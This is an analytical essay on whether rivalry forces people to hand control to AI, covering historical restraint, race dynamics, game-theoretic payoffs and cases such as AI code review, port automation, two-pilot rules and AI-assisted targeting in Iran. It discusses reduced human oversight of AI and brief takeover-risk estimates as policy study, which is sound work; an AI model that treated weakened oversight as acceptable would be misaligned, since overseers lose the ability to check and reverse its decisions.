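AI Impacts has studied peacetime restraint most closely in the case of nuclear power. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, finds that similar countries have had very different histories with the technology. France turned to reactors after the oil crisis of 1973 and gets 70% of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023.

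In the United States, regulation nearly amounted to a ban on new nuclear reactors. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Heninger concludes that political decisions can determine whether people use a technology, and that development is not inevitable.

His own figures also help explain why the refusal was possible. He estimates that under better regulation nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. If a fifth of American supply switched from coal to nuclear, the country would save $16 billion a year, which is 4% of what Americans spend on electricity but only about 0.06% of national income. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost nothing. Advantages this small would not allow a rival to overtake the United States.

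The harm to people was much greater. Heninger estimates that the same switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. But a country can bear such losses for decades without falling behind its competitors, because a loss weakens its competitive position only if a rival can exploit it.

Italy's refusal was neither complete nor permanent. About 5% of its electricity still comes from nuclear plants across its borders, according to The European's *Italy's nuclear return marks a victory for reason over fear*, so Italians refused reactors more consistently than they refused nuclear power. As the title suggests, Italy is now returning to nuclear power. S&P Global's *A multidimensional nuclear resurgence* describes a partial comeback across much of Europe after the gas and power crisis of 2021 to 2023.

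### A gain that nobody could pocket

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa compares nuclear power with two other cases. One is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives and perhaps trillions of dollars, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval. The other is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits for a thousandth of the cost.

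Korzekwa mainly doubts these cases because the benefits would have gone to everyone. Pfizer could not have collected the trillions that an earlier vaccine was worth, and a country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too. The cases show that people can forgo enormous value, which is surprising if technology follows its own logic. They are much weaker evidence against competitive determinism, which concerns the advantages one rival gains over another.

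Restraint can sustain itself, partly because regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get little thanks for approving something that goes well. Restraint also keeps a technology immature. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as engineers built more of them, until opposition and regulation from about 1970 left engineers with fewer chances to learn. Opponents of geoengineering argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, while opposition to experiments prevents anyone from finding out. *Resisted Technological Temptation*, AI Impacts' separate study of geoengineering, reports that scientists published only one or two papers a year on it before 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. This is Arthur's increasing returns in reverse, since each year without use leaves the technology less tempting than it would otherwise have become.

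### Cloned ponies and secret codes

Barnett and colleagues are right that human cloning so far proves little about whether societies can refuse useful technologies. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but a cloned child would need about twenty years to grow up, and nobody knows whether the adult would be useful to a rival power. Breeders clone animals when it pays, and some of Argentina's best polo players ride cloned ponies. Laws seem able to prevent human cloning because so few people want it. China imprisoned a scientist who created gene-edited babies.

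Strong encryption is Barnett and colleagues' best example. In the early 1990s the American government treated it as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, a device that would have let officials read coded messages. Barnett and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that the government prosecuted developers. It investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years but never charged him. But the policy did collapse, because programs crossed borders at almost no cost, businesses needed secure payments once they began selling online, and foreign companies were ready to supply what American ones could not export. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls.

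But this was one government trying to keep a tool from other people. So were two of the other failures that Barnett and colleagues list, Catholic monarchs' censorship of printing and Britain's ban on exporting machinery. None of these cases involved rivals agreeing to hold back, so they are poor evidence that such agreements must fail.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

Both sides can easily find examples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* aims to collect cases in which people declined a valuable technology because it would harm others. Such a search can show that restraint happens and what it looks like, but not how often people give in to temptation. Maas has a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but nobody can say whether that is a lot without knowing how many technologies were equally tempting.

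Some candidates will also turn out not to be cases of restraint. Maas's essay includes the Tokugawa ban on firearms, which was much less of a ban than English-language writers supposed. It attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but batteries were also poor and remained so for most of the century. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous. Such practical problems can stop a technology without any taboo. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish and says many of the cases need further study.

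He also points out an error that favours determinists: people who judge by the technologies around them will think adoption more inevitable than it was. A technology abandoned on paper has no factories or users and may leave little record. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and few people have heard of it because nobody built it. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and so mistake restraint for good engineering sense.

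A fairer test would start from forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Researchers could list everything that engineers and generals in 1960 expected to bring a large advantage within twenty years, including the things that later failed, and find out what became of each. They would still have to judge how good the forecasts were, but they could not choose cases by their outcome. The test would also cover only a few decades. AI Impacts observes that most of the known pauses have lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about whether people could refuse something for a thousand.

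### Which cases resemble delegation to AI?

Like nuclear power, delegating control to AI has a close substitute, which is the same AI with a person checking it. How close the substitute is depends on the work. An insurer might lose one per cent of revenue by keeping its reviewers, while a firm that trades in fractions of a second would lose its whole business if a person had to approve each order. Restraint should therefore be much easier for the insurer, and the narrower claim gives no reason to expect otherwise.

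AI's faster payoff weakens the comparison with reactors. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* objects that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find strict rules harder to defend than they did for reactors. This is a good point about using AI at all. A firm can remove the human check even faster, by dismissing its reviewers in an afternoon, but the gain from doing so may not be overwhelming.

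Most proposals for watching rivals concentrate on computing power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity, sees leverage here because the most advanced AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. AI Impacts is more doubtful, because a data centre training a new AI system may look just like one updating a search engine. Even perfect knowledge of the data centres would reveal only who was building AI systems, not whether the people who later used them could still check and reverse the systems' decisions.

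Within one country, a regulator can check how a hospital uses the system by reading its records, questioning its staff and counting how often doctors overrule it. Firms under one government are therefore in much the same position as drug companies that wanted faster trials, because one rule binds all of them and breaking it can damage a company's reputation as well as bring a fine. Countries have sustained this kind of restraint for decades, even when the public lost a great deal as a result.

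Restraint is harder to secure among armed forces. A satellite can find a reactor or a missile silo, but it cannot tell whether a drone's operator is able to stop it from firing. A country could also remove the operator with a software change, as easily as people once copied encryption programs, so each army would have to guess what the others had done. Biological weapons were nearly as hard to monitor, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty banning them for years, even though they promised much less in battle than a faster drone might. None of the seven cases shows lasting restraint over a technology that offered a large and immediate advantage, had no good substitute and could not be monitored by rivals. Whether military AI meets all three conditions depends on how much an army gains by removing the operator.

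## Can belief in an AI race create the race?

An army cannot easily see whether a rival has removed the operators from its drones, so it has to act on what it believes. Much of the competition over AI also depends on beliefs about what rivals are doing. The claim that rivalry forces people to delegate control depends on the rivalry being intense. But if companies and governments speed up mainly because they expect others to, their belief creates some of that rivalry. Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors expect it to and withdraw their money.

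### Why missiles became more accurate

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found something similar in the history of nuclear weapons. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he argued that improvements in missile accuracy were neither natural nor inevitable. Between the late 1950s and the 1980s, the typical miss distance of an American long-range missile fell from a mile or more to about a hundred metres. A nuclear missile aimed at a city does not need to land that close. Such accuracy matters mainly for destroying enemy missiles in their silos, and people in the Air Force and the guidance laboratories who wanted that ability had to win funding for it. The Navy built its first submarine missiles to threaten cities and cared much less about accuracy.

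Airliners and missiles used the same basic navigation technology, with gyroscopes and accelerometers that track a vehicle's movements without outside signals. Once the equipment drifted by only about a nautical mile per hour of flight, it was accurate enough for airlines, so manufacturers worked on cost and reliability instead, and accuracy levelled off. Missile engineers, however, expected accuracy to keep improving and promised their sponsors that it would, and the sponsors paid for the next improvement. MacKenzie concluded that a technical trend lasts partly because people believe it will last and invest accordingly. In a later paper, MacKenzie criticised economists, including Nelson and Winter, for treating such trends as natural.

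MacKenzie did not think belief was enough by itself. In *Introductory essay*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) insist that people shape "obdurate physical reality", and they concede a good deal to competitive determinism. They write that firms in a competitive market cannot stand still forever and that the threat of defeat in war also forces technical change. But rivals can still choose different ways to compete. American and Soviet designers both started from the German V-2 and ended up with significantly different missiles.

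### Moore's law

Moore's law is the most famous trend that an industry has planned around. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the most economical number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted from a graph with five points that chips would have 65,000 components by 1975, and he was about right.

The historian Paul Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, took the law as a reason to reconsider determinism. Chips had improved at a nearly constant rate for decades, through recessions, wars and changes of government. If social circumstances decide what a technology becomes, it is odd that they affected that rate so little.

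But the curve is less steady than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) shows in *Establishing Moore's Law* that people kept revising the law to fit events. Moore changed the doubling time to two years in 1975, and journalists later wrote 18 months. The density of the memory chips Mollick measured doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Moore's 1975 graph also left out 1965 to 1968, when designers were not yet making chips as complex as factories could produce. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles without explaining the gap, which made progress look smoother than it was.

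This answers only part of Ceruzzi's argument, because a steady doubling every 26 months for nearly two decades still needs explaining. Mollick attributes much of it to foreign competition, which grew fiercer once the industry had standardised its products. Misa (2019) also points to cooperation. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint "roadmaps" that set out the dimensions of chips years in advance. Firms making equipment for the next generation of chips could expect customers on the published date, and chip makers could expect to fall behind if they missed it.

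But belief cannot have started the trend. Moore recalled that in 1975, when chips had already been improving at the predicted rate for ten years, he did not think anybody was planning a business around his forecasts. Belief also could not rescue a technology that didn't work. Moore expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to keep the yearly doubling going until about 1980, but the device proved too sensitive to natural radiation, and progress slowed almost at once. Shared expectations seem to have regulated the pace of a trend that had already started because of physics and profit.

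An AI race could work in much the same way, with real gains from AI and a pace that depends partly on what everyone expects. An important difference is that a government cannot inspect a rival government's intentions the way a chip maker could buy a rival's chip and count the transistors.

### The race as a justification

People can also use determinism to justify what they already want to do. Sally Wyatt (2008), in *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, distinguishes this use, which she calls justificatory determinism, from determinism as a scholarly theory. An employer who wants to cut jobs, for example, can tell staff that new technology requires it. Wyatt thinks scholars should study such claims as well as refute them, because people act on them. According to MacKenzie and Wajcman, these claims are likely to make people ask how to adapt to a technology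 rather than how to shape it.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives many examples from AI. It traces American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the White House, citing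 it as a reason to loosen copyright rules, among other things.

Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, arguing that America had to stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, said that America would win by sharing its technology with the world. At least some of these companies probably decided what they wanted first and then cited the race to justify it.

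Self-interest does not make a claim false, and some people who warn about China plainly believe what they say. Transformer has interests too. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the research groups that shaped President Biden's China policy.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI makes the present course of AI look inevitable. Each company can say that if it doesn't build AGI, another will, and governments get an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. AI Now also doubted that the technology would get much further. Later progress has weakened that part of its case, but the argument about who benefits from talk of AGI doesn't depend on it.

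AI Now also describes an AI race in the 1980s, when fear of Japanese computing helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative did not meet its own goals, Japan's programme also disappointed, and the fear faded. Today's race may not end the same way, because the technology now works.

### What China and America are trying to do

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes the claim that the United States and China are both rushing towards AGI because whoever gets it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the other for good. He calls this a dangerous fiction, partly because believing it could make it true. An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, sets out the evidence about China.

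The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems by using AI across industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which many countries could use at once.

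Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, because a government that wanted a decisive weapon might not announce it. It is more telling that Beijing has not concentrated the country's computing power in one national project. A serious state attempt at AGI would probably need that concentration, which would be hard to hide. But China's restraint may partly reflect a shortage of chips, which the United States has tried to worsen with export controls since October 2022.

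Chinese companies are more clearly in a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have invested far less than American firms. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that people mistakenly project this competition between companies onto nations. The leading companies are fighting over market share, where one firm gains roughly what another loses, whereas countries can all gain from a technology that makes their economies more productive.

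American aims are easier to document. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. But American officials disagree about what winning means. Many of Biden's advisers worried about who would reach AGI first. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and his colleague David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Losing that contest would cost American companies a lot of money but would not threaten the country's survival, so the rivalry is much weaker than the first premise requires.

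The American declaration has already had some effect in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. One Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it describes how believing something about a rival could help make it true.

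### A contest without a finish

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest lacks the features of a race even if both countries want to win. The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but military AI has no such end point. Competitors also pick up a leader's advances. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but everyone could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Anthropic has reported that Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own.

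If leaders' progress also helps their rivals advance, a country that slows down loses less than the word "race" suggests. This weakens the premises that rivalry is intense and that those who hold back must lose. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. A few makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and know-how that are hard to copy.

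Arbel and Tokson are less convincing about AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to prevent such a system from gaining a permanent lead. That is a forecast, and even a temporary lead might be enough if a country used it to disable its rival. They accept that this is the one way to win permanently, but say that leaders who intend it should admit they are planning a war. A contest without a finishing line can also have losers, as when competition bankrupts a shop.

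Arbel and Tokson's argument about belief is stronger. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations look like a threat to another, which then makes its own. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race creates this dilemma, and that each round of spending then becomes evidence that the race is real. They also expect the pressure for speed to make people delegate too much to AI, especially in the armed forces.

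### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), who founded AI Impacts, makes the separate point that people can race even if winning would do them no good. She imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling horses in doesn't give a city a reason to want the biggest one.

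Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already described the idea as a game with numerical payoffs. Two players each decide whether to build, and building costs 1. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units of property. Grace then supposes that if either player builds AI, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. The table gives player A's average result against a rival, B.

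| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Both build | Only B builds | Only A builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −10 | +9 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

With these payoffs, if the chance of disaster is below 45%, A should build regardless of what B does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that people usually have in mind when they talk about an arms race, since both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. Above 90%, A should never build. Between 45% and 90%, A should do the same as B, so there is a race only if the players expect one.

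In that middle range we can also work out how much A must trust B for holding back to be the better choice. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% and A thinks B will build with probability *r*. Building then gives A −1 − 5*r* on average, and holding back gives −10*r*, so holding back is better only if *r* is below 20%. An adviser who persuades A that *r* is 30% instead of 10% changes A's best choice from holding back to building, even if B had no intention of building. If the chance of disaster is 75%, holding back is better until *r* reaches 80%.

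Grace says she made up the payoffs, and the thresholds change a lot when the payoffs do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from disaster. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Some heads of AI companies have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates restraint could be stable.

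But the people who decide may weigh winning and disaster differently from the public. Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that most of us hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care very much. A reader of the 2026 essay added that a leader who hopes advanced AI will cure ageing might see a choice between dying and living almost forever. For such a leader, *W* is enormous, so the threshold is much higher.

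### Caught in a race that belief began

A determinist can accept all of this and reply that how the race began no longer matters. If B is building, A must respond, however foolish B's reasons. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of this argument in which states race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. Grace's table supports the reply when the chance of disaster is in the middle range. At 50%, a player who is sure that the rival will build gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back.

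During the Cold War, for example, American politicians warned in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, which was actually behind, built more than 1,000 missiles of its own by about 1970. Neither government could have escaped the threat from these missiles by pointing out that the original "missile gap" was false.

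Even then, racing is not always the best response to a rival who races. Grace built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half the benefit of one side's safety work also reaches the other. In one case, she set the chance that unsafe AI would cause doom at only 7% and had the rival put everything into speed. The best policy was still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because making the rival's AI safer was better than winning with unsafe AI. This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety research.

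Anthropic's policy on pausing shows how the determinist's reply can influence a company that says it wants caution. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safety measures in place in time. A 2024 revision allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but required it to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders judged both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

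This is good evidence that a company can feel bound by its rivals, but much weaker evidence about the harm a pause would have done, because Anthropic did not try one. The company had also helped to spread the belief that now constrains it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. By withdrawing its promise, Anthropic gave its competitors less reason to expect restraint from anyone, which in Grace's game makes building the better choice. None of this answers Anthropic's point about the least careful developers, which would take either a rule that binds them too or evidence that other companies would follow if one paused.

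### How many people would have to change their minds?

The answer depends on which belief changes. A leader who decides that the prize is worthless can stop alone. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, and that this requires no treaty. If leaders came to believe that a certain kind of AI would almost certainly ruin whoever built it, good information would be enough to stop them, because each could act on it without waiting for the others.

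Leaders who think disaster is possible but far from certain also need to trust their rivals, and trust gets harder as the number of rivals grows. Take again the player who will hold back only if the chance of someone else building is below 20%. That player needs to be more than 80% confident that a single rival will hold back, but about 96% confident in each of five rivals who decide independently. One company's decision to hold back therefore achieves little among several close competitors, unless it persuades the others.

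Governments can reduce the number of parties that must trust one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all operate under American law, so a single statute could remove their need to trust one another. That would leave mainly Washington and Beijing, which would both have to change course at about the same time and have some way to check on each other. According to the 2026 essay, a treaty between them would need little enforcement once each was sure of the other, but getting to that point is the hard part. Either side could begin. Grace observes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that both slow down. Transformer reported in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

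A single government can make most decisions about delegating control to AI on its own. Politicians describe a race to build the most capable systems, and a hospital's requirement that a doctor approve an AI system's prescriptions hardly affects that race. Belief in the race affects hospitals mainly through politics, when lobbyists tell legislators that any regulation will help China. American legislators could reject that argument for hospitals, insurers and courts without waiting for the Chinese government.

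## What has decided how much control is handed to AI so far?

Companies, unions, regulators and armed forces made many decisions in 2025 and 2026 about how much to leave to machines. For each decision, we can ask how strong the rivalry was, who decided, what they handed over, what rule set a limit and whether that limit has held. Some of the machines, such as automated cranes, are much simpler than the latest AI systems, but the question of whether a person stays in control applies to them too.

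### A company that ordered its output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

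The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, relative to developers whose use did not change over the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and by about 46% after sustained heavy use. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it.

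The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, and the company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI systems reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Since the total had tripled, roughly nine times as many changes a month had no human reviewer. People also looked less closely at the rest. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved twice as many without comment. Towards the end of the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

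The company suffered no obvious harm. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Software is also an easy place to remove a check, because engineers can usually reverse a bad change within minutes of finding it.

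Competition between software companies is strong, but nothing in the study suggests that this company was losing customers to a faster rival. An executive set a target that counted merged changes whether or not anyone had read them. GE made a similar mistake at Lynn when it judged machinists by how long the tape ran. No outside rule required a human reviewer. The company removed much of the human review because its reviewers could not keep up, before anyone had shown that AI reviewers were as good.

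### More code, few more users

Writing more code is an advantage over rivals only if customers get something from it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; interactive agents, which work alongside a programmer; and autonomous agents, which carry out whole tasks. Autocomplete increased commits, the small saved changes that make up a program's history, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with autonomous agents as well.

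Most of that gain did not reach customers. MIT Sloan reports that developers who used AI started 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, and very high for two brands of petrol. A standard formula for production shows what 0.25 implies. Let *A* and *H* be the amounts of AI and human effort, each starting at 1, and suppose they are equally important at the start. Then

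output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180% and *H* does not change, output rises by 24%. If *A* grows without limit, output rises by only 26%, because people have to do the remaining work.

A company that keeps its human steps therefore loses little to a rival that writes far more code but also keeps its human steps. In terms of selection, extra apps that nobody uses give their makers almost no growth advantage. But the formula also explains why managers would want to automate the human steps. Once code is easy to produce, adding more of it achieves almost nothing, and the only large gain left comes from speeding up the work people still do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, that work was code review.

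### Why firms adopt AI

Surveys of motives are less informative than records of behaviour, but they give some idea of how much fear of rivals matters. The US Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 firms about AI and four other technologies in its 2019 Annual Business Survey. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that firms had several motives, including automating tasks previously done by workers. Few firms used AI then, so the survey is a poor guide to the present.

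In 2025, IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. The executives also said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected. IBM sells AI and advice about it, so it gains if executives fear falling behind, but the answers fit DiMaggio and Powell's argument that managers copy one another when they do not understand a technology well.

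The survey is about buying AI, though, and a company can buy it out of fear and still check everything it produces. Inside companies, the pressure to use AI often comes from senior management. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of all staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not start using the tools. Those engineers had no choice about using AI, but that was their employer's decision.

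### Cranes on the American coast

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts won a written limit on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, took 45,000 workers out on strike for three days in October 2024 and stopped container traffic from Maine to Texas. The employers offered to raise pay by 62% over six years, but the two sides still had to agree on automation. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said the agreement let the ports introduce more technology if they also hired workers, but did not let them automate fully.

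The *Master Contract* between the ILA and the employers' bargaining group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), runs until 30 September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote operation of the large cranes that lift containers off ships. The smaller gantry cranes that stack containers in the yard may be remote-controlled, but an ILA member must control the movement of cargo to and from ships and trucks. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it needs at least one operator for each new crane of this kind.

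For other new technology, an employer must first notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to reach a settlement, after which an arbitrator makes a final decision. The union can therefore delay partial automation and bargain over jobs, but it cannot block the technology forever. Fortune (2024) reports that the previous contract was stricter because it ruled out semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing. A terminal that breaks the new rules must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

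A dispute in Virginia has already tested the limit. According to WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025), the union said its members found new semi-automated cranes being installed at a Norfolk terminal in April 2025, a month after the contract was signed. It sued the port authority, alleging interference with the contract. A federal judge dismissed the case but allowed the union to file it again. According to World Port Development's *Lawsuit against Virginia Port over automation brought by longshore union dismissed* (2026), the judge acknowledged that the terminal's operator had installed the cranes without consulting the union. However, judges usually take a plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage, so this is not a finding that the operator broke the contract. The dispute also concerns the procedure for partial automation, not the ban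 on full automation.

Ports abroad have automated much further. Robot vehicles have carried containers in Rotterdam since the 1990s. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones. All ten American ports used some automation, such as gates that read truck details, but only four used automated equipment to move containers. The foreign ports generally used more, partly because they handled more containers and partly because labour supply differed.

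American ports do not seem to have lost much business because of the difference. S&P Global notes that they rarely compete with foreign ports, since cargo bound for New York cannot be unloaded in Shanghai instead. The size of automation's advantage is also uncertain. Some operators told GAO that automated equipment stacked containers more densely, while others said it moved them more slowly than ordinary equipment. GAO found too few studies to draw broad conclusions.

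American ports compete with one another, but the contract removes some of the pressure to automate. It covers employers along the whole East Coast, so Savannah cannot take ships from Charleston by automating fully. The rival employers changed the rules by agreement, without a new law. The contract does not cover the West Coast, where, according to Fortune, a different union accepted a deal that let managers introduce new technology, and California ports were the first to bring in driverless vehicles, which eliminated hundreds of jobs. The two coasts share a national government and many of the same shipping companies, so their unions' deals explain a good deal of the difference.

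The East Coast union and employers have also made concessions where a rival could take the work. They used to charge carriers $5.10 a ton for benefits funds on cargo to and from the Caribbean. From 2015 they charged only 55 cents at ports from Jacksonville to Texas, because the full charge made it harder for carriers that used union labour to compete. Competition limited what the union could demand on that route through prices that both sides could see.

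### The second pilot

Airlines compete hard on fares and spend a lot on pilots, so they have a reason to want fewer. European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed a research project on two ways to relax this requirement. The first would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. The second, which would come later, would have one pilot fly the whole journey.

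EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently show that, with current cockpits, one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. The main difficulties were that a lone pilot might fall ill, get drowsy or need the toilet, and that a colleague who had just woken up might take some time to think clearly. A lone pilot also has nobody to check their work. The project was not about replacing pilots with AI, but if the only pilot at the controls lost consciousness, the aircraft would fly for a while with nobody able to check or reverse what its systems did.

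The two-pilot rule has held so far. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which tests advanced cockpit automation, to stay at the research stage for some years. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reports that EASA does not foresee single-pilot airliners within a decade. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the finding but warned that the motives for cutting crews remained.

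Competition has done little to remove the second pilot because the same rule binds all the airlines. Under that rule, supporters of single-pilot flights had to show that these would be as safe as flights with two pilots, and EASA did not have to prove that they would crash. At the software company, the number of unreviewed changes rose without anyone first having to show that skipping review was as safe.

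### Targets in Iran

If competition forces people to hand control to AI anywhere, it is most likely to do so in war. American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

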